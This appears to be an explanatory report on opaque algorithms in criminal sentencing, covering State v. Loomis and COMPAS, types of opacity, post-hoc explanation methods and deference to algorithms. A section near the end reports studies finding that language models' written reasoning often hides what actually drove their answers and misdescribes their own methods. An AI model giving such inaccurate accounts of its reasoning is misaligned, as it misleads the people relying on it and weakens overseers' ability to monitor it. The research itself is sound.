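# Accepting Decisions That Cannot Be Explained: Opaque Systems and Criminal Sentencing

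## Sentencing, risk scores and the Loomis case

A system is opaque when the person who needs to know how it turns inputs into an output cannot get that information in a usable form. It may be a computer program whose owner keeps the formula secret, or one so complicated that even its makers cannot follow it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether people should accept a serious decision that rests on such a system, and they often discuss criminal sentencing as an example. A wrong sentence can take years from someone's life, and the defendant cannot choose a different court. Judges, unlike most people who use software at work, also have a duty to give reasons for their decisions.

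In the United States, much of the argument concerns a program called COMPAS and the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sent to prison in 2013 after reading his COMPAS scores. Loomis appealed, arguing partly that he could not find out how the program had calculated his scores.

### What a sentence is for

Once a verdict establishes that a defendant committed a crime, the court decides the sentence, which can be a fine, probation (living in the community under supervision and on conditions), prison, or some mixture. A defendant who pleads guilty goes straight to sentencing without a verdict. A judge usually decides the sentence alone.

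Legislatures set a sentencing range for each crime, or just a maximum, and judges choose a sentence within it. This freedom, called sentencing discretion, is wide. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, so a judge can consider a person's work record, drug use, past arrests and even alleged crimes that never led to a conviction. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, later submitted to the US Supreme Court in the Loomis case, government lawyers Wall, Blanco and colleagues found few constitutional limits on what a judge may consider. A judge may not base a sentence on race, some uses of gender, or materially false information that the defendant had no effective chance to correct.

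Judges have discretion in sentencing, but they must still explain their decisions. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state supreme court's opinion, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) restated the Wisconsin rule that a sentence must rest on an "explained judicial reasoning process" and that an appeal court can overturn one that does not. The judge must weigh the gravity of the offence, the character of the offender and the need to protect the public, and then explain how these led to the sentence.

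The debate over what a sentence should achieve is older than risk scores. Bradley repeated the usual list of four aims, and many philosophers add condemnation as a fifth.

- Desert, which lawyers call retribution: the offender should get the punishment that the wrong deserves. Only the past matters here.
- Deterrence: punishment, or the threat of it, puts this offender and other people off committing crimes.
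- Incapacitation: someone in prison cannot harm the public outside it.
- Rehabilitation: treatment, training or supervision can make a person less likely to offend again.
- Condemnation: the sentence expresses in public how wrong the offence was. A heavy fine and a month in prison may cost someone the same amount of money without expressing the same thing.

These aims can conflict. A frail man of eighty who killed someone decades ago may deserve a long sentence even though nobody now needs protection from him. An addict who shoplifts every week deserves little punishment but will very probably steal again.

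### Risk scores and COMPAS

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested or convicted again within a set period. The method is similar to how car insurers price a policy. Statisticians take the records of many past offenders, find which facts were associated with new offences, and give each fact a weight. Applying those weights to the same facts about a new person produces a score.

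American agencies used risk assessment instruments to supervise released offenders as early as 1923, according to Wall and colleagues. Courts began using them in sentencing much more recently. By 2016 Kentucky required judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, and several other states allowed their judges to do so. Risk scores don't have to be opaque. Brenner (2020) notes that some states use transparent arithmetic scoring, while others rely on commercial tools. Ohio, Indiana and Missouri developed public instruments, so a defendant there can see every variable and how much it counts.

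COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that Northpointe, now trading as equivant, designed to help corrections departments decide where to place offenders, how to manage them and what treatment to plan. It draws on the person's criminal file and an interview. Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* describes a 137-item questionnaire covering past crimes, relationships, lifestyle, personality, family background, education and social exclusion. The judge sees a bar chart with separate scores for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. Each score ranks the person against a comparison group, so an eight does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a new crime.

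Sources differ on how many of the 137 answers affect those bars. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, describes COMPAS as based on up to 137 variables. *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company equivant's reply to a critical study, says the risk assessment uses six inputs and the great majority of the items belong to a separate assessment of needs, such as housing, work and treatment for addiction. Loomis's own report listed 21 questions about his criminal history. These figures may be compatible, since one input can combine several answers, but Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so outsiders could not read it to check.

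Even a perfect forecast would not settle what the punishment should be. The shoplifter in the example above would score far higher than the old man, but hardly anyone thinks she should therefore serve longer. Risk is relevant to incapacitation and rehabilitation, but not to what someone deserves for a past act or how strongly a court should condemn it. For this reason, Bradley called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence, and quoted scholars who warned against giving offenders more time than they morally deserve.

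A high score also does not show that prison would help. The American Bar Association, which recommended risk tools to the states, worried that locking up low-risk people with high-risk ones can make the low-risk people more likely to reoffend. Somebody must also decide how many months in prison a given chance of a new crime justifies, a value judgment that cannot be derived from arrest records.

### State v. Loomis

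On 11 February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed that Loomis was driving and charged him, as a repeat offender, with recklessly endangering safety, fleeing a traffic officer, driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, possessing a firearm as a felon, and possessing a short-barrelled shotgun or rifle. Loomis denied any part in the shooting. By his account, which his lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), gave in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, an acquaintance came to his flat later that evening and asked for a lift, and the two men briefly fled when police tried to stop the car on that trip.

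In May Loomis pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving without consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in", meaning the judge could still consider them when choosing a sentence within the range for the two admitted crimes. Those two crimes carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years. At the plea hearing, Judge Scott Horne warned Loomis that he would treat the shooting as a serious aggravating factor.

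A corrections officer then prepared a presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender, and attached a COMPAS assessment. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The report also included a caution that such scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison.

At the sentencing in August the prosecutor cited the scores anyway, as factors in choosing the sentence. Horne reviewed Loomis's criminal history, sporadic employment, treatment needs and the events of February, and concluded that Loomis had at least been in the car during the shooting. He told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools. He sentenced Loomis to six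 years in prison followed by five years of supervision in the community.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that judges had very little idea how COMPAS compared a defendant with other people, and did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused. He said the score had been "simply corroborative" and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

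Horne sentenced Loomis to six years, though people often retell the case as one in which a secret algorithm did. COMPAS produces only scores, and Horne had plenty of other grounds for the sentence, above all the shooting charges and the long record. Loomis's lawyer accepted at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. There is some doubt about how little the score mattered, because Horne gave his assurance well over a year after the sentencing, when his decision was under attack, and Rosenberg points out that the state's court of appeals thought he had relied on the assessment. But the evidence shows at most that the score added weight to a conclusion that had other strong support.

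#### The three complaints

Loomis's argument was that the use of COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

Loomis first complained that he could not check whether the information behind his sentence was accurate. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had thrown out a death sentence because the judge relied partly on a report that the defence never saw. Loomis compared the COMPAS formula to that hidden report. Bradley found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the scores as the judge, including the questions about his record and the answers, such as twelve earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answers or argue that other facts showed the score was mistaken.

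This deals with errors in the inputs but not with errors in how the program weighs them. Even Wall and colleagues, who defended the ruling, accepted that a secret method might contain a flaw that a defendant could not effectively counter with other evidence. They thought the law tolerates some secrecy of this sort. For instance, federal judges may receive a probation officer's confidential sentencing recommendation, as long as the defendant can see the facts the officer relied on.

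Loomis complained that a sentence should fit the person, whereas COMPAS compares people with groups. Northpointe conceded in its guide for practitioners that the tool predicts how groups behave, not what an individual will do. Wisconsin's corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. Bradley agreed that Loomis would have had a serious point if the score had determined his sentence, but she thought that, as one factor among several, it gave the judge more information about him. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases, and she expected judges to exercise the same freedom to disagree.

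Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. He believed the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with other men. Neither side could prove its view because the formula was secret. The court held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Judge Horne relied on gender. The justices therefore approved the program's use of gender without finding out how the program used it.

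#### The holding and the warnings

In July 2016 all seven justices upheld the sentence. They ruled that a Wisconsin judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor when a judge assesses whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Within those limits, Bradley allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether supervision would work, and set its conditions.

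These rules are hard to apply together. They could mean that a low score may keep someone out of prison but a high score may not put them there. But an assessment of whether supervision would work can also count against a defendant, and for many defendants the alternative to supervision is prison. Horne named the risk tools among his grounds for ruling out probation, which looks very much like using them to decide on prison. The court avoided this problem by finding that he had given the score "little or no weight".

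It also ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment carry five written warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, and can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as higher risk.
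- The program compares defendants with a national sample. Nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders followed an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the court cited this investigation. The justices also noted studies on both sides of the wider question of accuracy, but declined to endorse any of them.

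*State v. Loomis*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment named after the case, argues that the warnings will probably change little. Judges learn from them that criticisms exist, but not how strong the criticisms are or how much to discount a score. The comment suggests that courts instead consider excluding assessments whose method is secret.

Two justices wrote separately, including Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who was concerned about the word "rely." The court had been asked whether judges may *rely* on COMPAS, and the majority had answered that they may *consider* it. She wrote that considering a score means weighing it along with other things, while relying on it means depending on it, which would violate due process. Her distinction is close to the one between advisory use, where a decision-maker treats a system's output as one consideration among others, and deference, where they adopt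 the output because the system gave it.

The other concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, examined opacity in more depth. She would have required any judge who considers a risk tool to set out on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. She thought this would give appeal courts something to review, and give the defendant and the public an explanation they could understand. She also acknowledged that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief on the subject when "the court needed all the help it could get."

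Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. In *Brief in Opposition*, Wisconsin's lawyers, Schimel and Tseytlin (2017), described the issue as whether a judge may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. The Supreme Court asked for the federal government's opinion, and Wall and colleagues advised against a hearing. They wrote that the questions were new and important, but that lower courts had barely begun to examine them and Loomis would probably gain nothing from winning, since Horne would have passed the same sentence anyway. They added that some uses of a secret formula might be unlawful, such as denying a defendant access to the facts that went into the score or letting the score fix a presumptive prison term. The case's docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 16-6387* (2016), records that the Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, which left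 undecided who was right.

### Four questions in one case

People who disagree about Loomis are often answering different questions.

The Wisconsin justices did not have to directly address whether a judge may rely on something that nobody in court can examine, because they found that Horne had not relied on the score. The question would arise directly if a judge had less information about the defendant and a more persuasive program. Roggensack's answer was no, but she did not consider whether a very accurate program might deserve more trust than the judge's own guess.

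Loomis agreed to plead guilty and to let the court consider the dropped charges. The COMPAS assessment came afterwards, with the presentence report, and the opinion does not mention anyone asking whether he accepted it as a basis for his sentence. Even if he had agreed in the hope of a low score, it is not obvious that he would have lost his right to complain about a high one.

Whether a secret score is acceptable also depends on why judges give reasons. If they give reasons so that the defendant can catch mistakes, a published formula or thorough independent testing might serve the same purpose. If the state owes a person an account of why it is locking them up, a secret score leaves part of that account out even when the score is correct.

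It may matter that prison was at stake. *Gardner* concerned a death sentence, though a Wisconsin appeal court later saw no reason to limit its reasoning to capital cases. Loomis seems to have thought that it mattered what the tool was used for. He did not challenge the use of COMPAS outside sentencing, and he accepted that a judge could look at its assessment of his needs, but he objected to a judge using the risk scores to decide how to punish him.

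## What it means that a system's reasoning cannot be inspected

Loomis could not find out how COMPAS calculated his scores, and neither could the judge, but Northpointe's own statisticians presumably could. Calling the program opaque therefore means little unless we specify to whom. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system.

He begins with a definition by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who studied computer simulation. Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. Durán and Formanek later reworded the definition around justification, so that a process is opaque if the person cannot access, or cannot survey, all the steps that justify the result.

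By either standard a pocket calculator is opaque to nearly everyone who owns one, and nobody minds. People mind opacity when it keeps them from getting something they need, and different people need different things. Loomis wanted the weights to argue that his score was too high. An appeal judge may only need to know whether the score used something the law forbids. An engineer looking for a fault needs the code. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel describes a program that diagnoses illness. A full record of its calculations would help the people who maintain it but be useless to the doctor.

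### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, sorts opaque systems by what makes them opaque, which also shows what could be done about each.

Proprietary opacity arises when a company withholds information about its system to protect its investment. A court can order the company to disclose the information. COMPAS is opaque in this way. Chesterman reports that its score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs a person's history of violence and of breaking rules against their age, age at first arrest and level of education. Statisticians have used equations of this kind for decades, so one who had the weights could have explained Loomis's score to the Wisconsin justices.

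Complex opacity comes from a lack of expertise. Some systems take specialist skill to understand, often because many people have added to them over the years. Creel describes how climate modellers patch their software with fixes that make it run but have no basis in theory, until even competent programmers struggle to say what the whole program does. Courts regularly call expert witnesses on difficult subjects, and Chesterman thinks they can do so here. But someone has to pay the expert, which is an obstacle for most defendants.

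Chesterman uses the term "natural opacity" for the opacity of systems that even their designers cannot explain. It arises with some kinds of machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit past examples, rather than following a rule written by programmers. A neural network, the best-known kind, passes information through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and sends the result on. A large network can have many millions of these weights. Its designers can read every weight and still be unable to explain, in terms a person could use, why the network produced a certain output. When Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its programmers could not explain how it had arrived at its strategies.

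A court order does little to overcome natural opacity, since the company would just hand over the model's weights. It is also unclear how much an expert would help. Chesterman sees a few options: find new forms of explanation, accept that some decisions will go unexplained, or keep machines out of certain decisions.

Müller makes a similar division according to who doesn't know how the system works. With "shallow" opacity, the person affected doesn't know, but the institution does or could find out. With "standard" opacity, the experts don't know either. With "deep" opacity, the experts could never know. Evidence that a program's current engineers have failed to explain it is therefore not enough to show that it is deeply opaque.

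These kinds of opacity look alike to a defendant at first, because he gets a number with no explanation. But his complaint depends on which kind he faces. If the opacity is shallow, somebody with power over him has chosen to keep him ignorant and could choose otherwise. The sources of opacity can also combine. When a company keeps a neural network secret, for example, removing the secrecy only exposes the complexity underneath. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best way to make a system transparent varies, and these cases support their claim.

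### The rule, the code and the single run

Creel sets secrecy aside and asks what skilled people with full access could still fail to know. She distinguishes three levels of transparency.

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the general rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a risk score, this would be the list of factors and their weights.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule.
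- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data that went in and the machine that did the work.

A person can have any of these without the others. A state might publish its scoring rule while a coding mistake makes the program do something else. Creel gives a real example from cosmology, where scientists ran the same calculation on two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors unknown to their field. Conversely, an engineer can trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to a case and still be unable to state any general rule that the network follows.

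Run transparency is easy to overlook. Creel mentions telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory and corrupt the data. Reading the code would not reveal this. Her other example is risk scores used in bail and sentencing, many of which count earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the arrest records carry that difference into the score, and someone who studied only the formula and the code would find nothing wrong. They would have to ask how the police made those arrests. So publishing the COMPAS equation would have answered Loomis's complaint about weights but not every complaint about the score.

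Justice Bradley replied that Loomis could correct wrong answers. In Creel's terms, this offered Loomis some run transparency, but he had objected mostly to a lack of functional transparency.

### Causes and justifications

Someone who had all three levels would know exactly how the score came about, but might still not know why the sentence was right.

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh distinguishes three kinds of explanation. An intentional explanation gives the considerations that a person took to favour an action and that moved them to do it. A causal explanation gives whatever brought the action about, which need not be anything the person had in mind. In Vredenburgh's example, Aruna fails to collect her friend from the airport because she is ill. The illness caused the failure, but Aruna did not treat it as a reason. A normative explanation gives the reasons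 that actually favour the action, whether or not anyone acted on them.

A criminal sentence can have an intentional, a causal and a normative explanation. Judge Horne said he chose prison because of the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, which is an intentional explanation. A causal explanation might include these factors and others he never mentioned and may not have noticed, such as the effect of seeing three high bars on a chart. A normative explanation would give the reasons why six years was the right punishment for what Loomis did.

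Suppose researchers can trace every calculation that turned a defendant's file into a risk score of eight, and can show that the score added a year to his sentence. One of the facts that raised his score was that he left school at fifteen. The researchers can explain what caused the extra year, but this doesn't settle the main question of whether he should spend longer in prison because he left school early. Even if data on reoffending showed that leaving school early helps to predict crime, it would not follow that a court is entitled to punish him more heavily for it.

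Vredenburgh finds the same gap in hiring. Some employers check applicants' credit scores, and an applicant may learn that she was rejected because of hers. But she probably doesn't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one. Without knowing why the employer used the score, she can hardly argue that the employer was wrong. Vredenburgh takes this as a ground for a right to explanation, which a later section examines.

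Müller thinks that people who ask "why?" about a decision like this usually want a justification and would not be satisfied with a list of causes. He also doubts that anyone should expect the justification from the machine. He thinks people need the humans who use a system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. On that view, a judge could owe the defendant a full explanation even if the program that produced the score could never provide one.

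### A points card and a neural network

An invented case shows how much easier a simple system is to inspect. A court uses a printed card to score offenders from zero to ten. Each earlier conviction adds one point, up to five. Being under 25 adds three points, and any past breach of supervision adds two. The court treats a score of seven or more as high risk. A 23-year-old man with three convictions and one breach scores eight. A court in the next county uses a large neural network that takes in several hundred facts about each offender, and the network also gives him an eight.

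| Question | Points card | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What mattered? | Age and convictions added three points each, and the breach two | An engineer can trace every calculation, but the effect of one fact may depend on hundreds of others |
| What would have changed the result? | Anyone can work it out: without the breach he scores six | Someone with access can change a fact and run the program again |
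| Was an input wrong? | He has three facts to check | He has hundreds to check and does not know which ones matter |
| Why should this factor count? | The card does not say | The network does not say |

The card is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow every step from input to output, so the man can use it to make his case. If one of the three convictions belongs to somebody else with the same name, he can work out that correcting the error would lower his score only to seven, which is still high, and that he would do better to spend his time disputing the breach.

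An official can find out what the network would have decided if the man had been 25 by changing his age and running it again, without understanding how it works. The answer will be exact for that one change. But the official must be willing to run the test, and with several hundred facts there are far too many combinations to try them all. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, make the same point about an imaginary law school that chooses its students with a network. A rejected applicant could learn what she needed only by running the model herself on one combination of marks after another.

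Babic and Cohen describe interpretability as a spectrum with no sharp boundary. They point out that even a simple threshold rule would stop being useful to applicants if they had to enter 10,000 values. This report later takes up the separate dispute over whether simple models predict as well as complicated ones.

The card has no advantage on the last question in the table. The man can read on it that his youth added three points. A criminologist could add that young offenders are more likely to be arrested again, which explains why youth helps with prediction. But many people think that youth makes an offender less to blame, and if they are right, his youth is also a reason for a shorter sentence. Someone has to decide which consideration should prevail, and the card records only that someone once made that decision.

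### Explanations built after the fact

Engineers have tried to get something like the card's answers out of systems like the network. A post-hoc explanation is an account built after the fact to approximate what an opaque system did. One of the best-known methods is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. Applied to the 23-year-old's score, it would go roughly like this:

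1. Describe his case in terms a person can understand, such as "under 25" or "has broken supervision".
2. Create many variations of the case by changing some of these facts, and record the network's score for each.
3. Give more weight to the variations that are most like the real case.
4. Find a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few factors, that comes close to the network's scores on those variations.
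5. Present the factors with the largest weights as the explanation.

The fourth step is a piece of mathematics. LIME looks for the simple model *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the network's output for a variation *z*, and *g*(*z*) is the simple model's output for the same variation. The squared difference measures how far apart the two outputs are. The multiplier π(*z*) is larger for variations close to the real case, and the penalty Ω(*g*) grows as the simple model gets more complicated. Another popular method, SHAP, uses an idea from game theory to give each factor its average contribution to the output. It too is reliable only near the real case.

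The explanation describes a second model, a simple formula that behaves like the original system for cases close to the one being explained. As Creel notes, the original system never builds or uses this formula.

Babic and Cohen think this makes such explanations misleading, and they show how with their law school example. The school judges applicants by their test score and university grade average. On a graph, the network's boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, and the explanation is a straight line that lies close to the curve in the middle. An applicant with a very high test score of 175 is far from the middle, and the line would lead her to conclude that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough. The network requires at least 3.4, so she could spend a year preparing and be rejected again.

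Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would normally draw a new line for her, but they think this makes things worse, because two rejected applicants would receive different formulas. If the applicants compared them, they might find that each would have been admitted under the other's formula. The school would seem to be making up a rule for each person to fit a result it had already reached. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

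They compare the method to a court clerk explaining a decision to a prisoner who has just been denied parole. The clerk does not know what the judge was thinking, so she looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone who won parole had earned a school diploma in prison. She tells the prisoner he lost because he had no diploma. The pattern is real, but she could as easily have noticed that all the successful prisoners wore blue T-shirts.

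The comparison slightly understates what LIME can do. The clerk has only the decisions the judge made that morning, whereas LIME can test the network on altered cases. A clerk who could ask the judge to decide the same case again with a different T-shirt would soon find that the T-shirt made no difference. The rest of the objection is stronger. The people who apply LIME choose how to measure closeness and how heavily to penalise complexity, and the mathematics doesn't determine which choice is correct. Different choices can produce different lists of reasons for the same man.

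Creel is more favourable to LIME. She accepts that it would be little use for finding most faults in the original system, but thinks it gives people real access to the features that matter near a particular case. If the explanation for a diagnosis of short sight lists toe injuries, a doctor can tell that the program has learned something odd. Vredenburgh also thinks a simple rule can explain a complex process even when it is only approximately true. How accurate the rule has to be depends on what the person wants it for. A rough list may be enough to show that a risk program relies heavily on postcode. A prisoner planning how to lower his score before his next hearing needs something more exact, and he can't tell whether the approximation is accurate for his case.

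Other scholars doubt that the real causes of a decision matter so much. Gillian Hadfield argues that people mostly want to know whether a decision can be justified under the rules of their community. A bank whose program rejects a loan application can cite the applicant's low income if her income really is too low, even if nobody knows what drove the program's decision. The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen had earlier made a similar argument about human officials, who she said may in many legal settings justify a decision with reasons other than the ones that moved them.

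Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants long sentences out of racism and always says that they showed no remorse. Lack of remorse might be an acceptable reason in any single case. But the judge never holds it against white defendants, and anyone who checks only whether the stated reason is acceptable will miss this. The example is strong for sentencing, where people care a great deal about equal treatment. It shows that a respectable justification can hide a cause that would discredit the decision, though it does not refute Hadfield completely, since her bank would still have to say something true and relevant about each applicant. Babic and Cohen add that judges may be unable to report their own real motives, whereas designers can build a program simple enough that people can see how it really works.

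### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text until it can continue a passage convincingly. Unlike COMPAS, such a model could read a case file, propose a sentence and write several pages of reasons for it in the style of a judge. Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. The explanation then comes with the decision, so nobody has to construct it afterwards, but it is more output from the same opaque network. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

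In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in about 25 per cent of these cases, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. In the other cases, the reasoning argued for the new answer as though the hint had played no part.

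Planted hints are a harsh test, and results on ordinary questions look better. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes both times, with a plausible argument for each. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did this in about 13 per cent of cases, while several stronger models did so in well below 1 per cent. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Developers also read models' written reasoning to catch misconduct, and it can be useful for that even when it is incomplete.

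A defence lawyer could run the same kind of test on a sentencing model by changing the defendant's name or neighbourhood, keeping everything else the same, and asking again. If the proposed sentence went from four years to six and the written reasons still included only his record, she would have found a cause that the reasons left out. She would need access to the model and many repetitions, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. The test would also find only the influences she thought to check.

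Interpretability researchers try to avoid that limit by examining the network's internal activity directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace how the model produced particular answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

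The researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their stand-in for the original network is also an approximation, so part of Babic and Cohen's objection still applies. They could, however, test their conclusions by altering the original network's activity and watching how its answers changed. Tracing a network's reasoning about a case file of dozens of pages is far harder than tracing its reasoning about a short sum.

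A judge can still assess a model's written reasons as an argument. If those reasons show that four years is the right sentence, it is right regardless of how the model arrived at it. But she cannot assume that those reasons led the model to propose it, so she has little basis for expecting the model to propose four years for the next defendant to whom they apply equally well.

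## Deferring, taking advice and keeping the final say

A judge may receive a risk score of eight, or a proposed sentence of four years, from a program that nobody can explain to her. She can ignore it, take it as advice, or defer to it by adopting its answer in place of her own.

A judge can agree with a score without deferring to it. If Judge Horne really would have passed the same sentence on Loomis without the score, he did not defer. A judge defers if a different score on the same file would have changed the decision to match, and takes advice if it would have moved the decision only part of the way. Judges can't easily tell how they would have decided with a different score, so the best evidence comes from researchers who compare many cases.

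Deference can also be partial. A judge may accept a program's forecast that a man will probably be arrested again and still decide for herself whether that is a reason to lock him up.

### Delegating and following rules

A judge who defers still has the power to decide. She could refuse to sign the order, and an appeal court can ask her why she signed it. Delegation removes that power, as would happen if a legislature let a program release or detain people without a judge looking at their files. The defendant may be detained either way, but a law that forbids delegation may not prevent deference.

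Following a sentencing guideline is different from both. The US Congress passed an Act in 1984 under which a commission wrote guidelines for the federal courts, and judges had to apply them until 2005. A judge looked up the offence and its features in the commission's tables to find a range of months. The top of the range could be at most a quarter higher than the bottom. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, describes these guidelines as algorithms written by a committee instead of a computer.

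The judge, the defendant and the appeal court could all read the guideline, so any of them could catch a mistake in applying it. The judge also had to follow it even if she thought it unwise, because a body with legal authority had made it. A risk score has no such authority, so the only good reason to adopt one is that it is likely to be right.

Judges still disliked the mandatory guidelines. According to Donohue, they complained less about accuracy than about losing discretion, and they resented the lack of any rationale behind the rules. One early draft would have required them to calculate the fourth root of the property damage. Some resistance to risk scores may therefore have little to do with opacity, since a published formula can provoke it too.

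Donohue expects machine-learning scores to influence judges more than advisory guidelines do. About half of federal sentences in 2018 fell outside the range in the guidelines, which by then were only advisory. A score is a single precise number that concerns only incapacitation, so he fears it will lead judges to neglect the other aims of a sentence. He calls this "philosophy anchoring", after the tendency to give too much weight to one readily available piece of evidence. The evidence from courts that have used risk scores, discussed below, gives his fear limited support.

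### The case for deferring without understanding

Most people reasonably take medicines whose chemistry they couldn't explain. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a general account of when such deference is reasonable. According to his normal justification thesis, if a person would act better on the reasons she already has by following someone else's directives than by working things out herself, the other person normally has authority over her. A diabetic, for example, has reason to keep her blood sugar steady. If she does so better with her doctor's doses than with doses she picks herself, the doctor has authority over her on that subject.

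Raz added that an authority's directive replaces the reasons behind it. Suppose two business partners take a quarrel to an arbitrator, who hears both sides and rules. If one partner then weighs the ruling against his original arguments, he defeats the purpose of having an arbitrator and counts those arguments twice, because the arbitrator has already considered them.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the same idea to belief. She argued that if I can see that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by judging the evidence myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

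Raz and Zagzebski were writing about people. Durán and Formanek made a related case for computers in 2018. They argued that a scientist can be justified in trusting a simulation she cannot follow if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the calculation. Scientists test the code on problems with known answers, compare its results with measurements, check that small changes in the assumptions don't overturn the results, and look at how well similar programs have done.

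Put together and applied to a court, the argument runs as follows:

1. A judge who needs a forecast of reoffending should make it as accurate as she can.
2. On past cases, the system has forecast reoffending more accurately than judges have.
3. The system is therefore more likely than this judge to be right about this defendant.
4. Someone who would be right more often by adopting a source's answers than by forming her own should adopt them in place of her own.
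5. So the judge should adopt the system's forecast for this defendant, although she cannot follow how the system reached it.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone knowing how the system works internally, which makes it attractive when the system is a neural network and the alternative is a judge's hunch.

### Past cases and this defendant

Comparing a system's accuracy with a judge's is difficult because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, discuss this as the selective labels problem, in which judges' decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see. A system that predicts correctly for 70 per cent of the people judges released may be less accurate for the people they usually jail.

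Even a sound figure of 70 per cent is an average, and it may not apply to an unusual defendant. If he lost the use of his legs last year, or grew up in a country that kept no records of juvenile crime, the data may contain hardly anyone like him. The usual remedy is to check how well the system does on similar cases. But which cases count as similar depends on which facts the system uses and how it combines them, and a judge can't see this in an opaque system. She can see that a printed points card leaves out paralysis, but with a neural network she can't tell whether her defendant is unusual in ways that affect the system's output.

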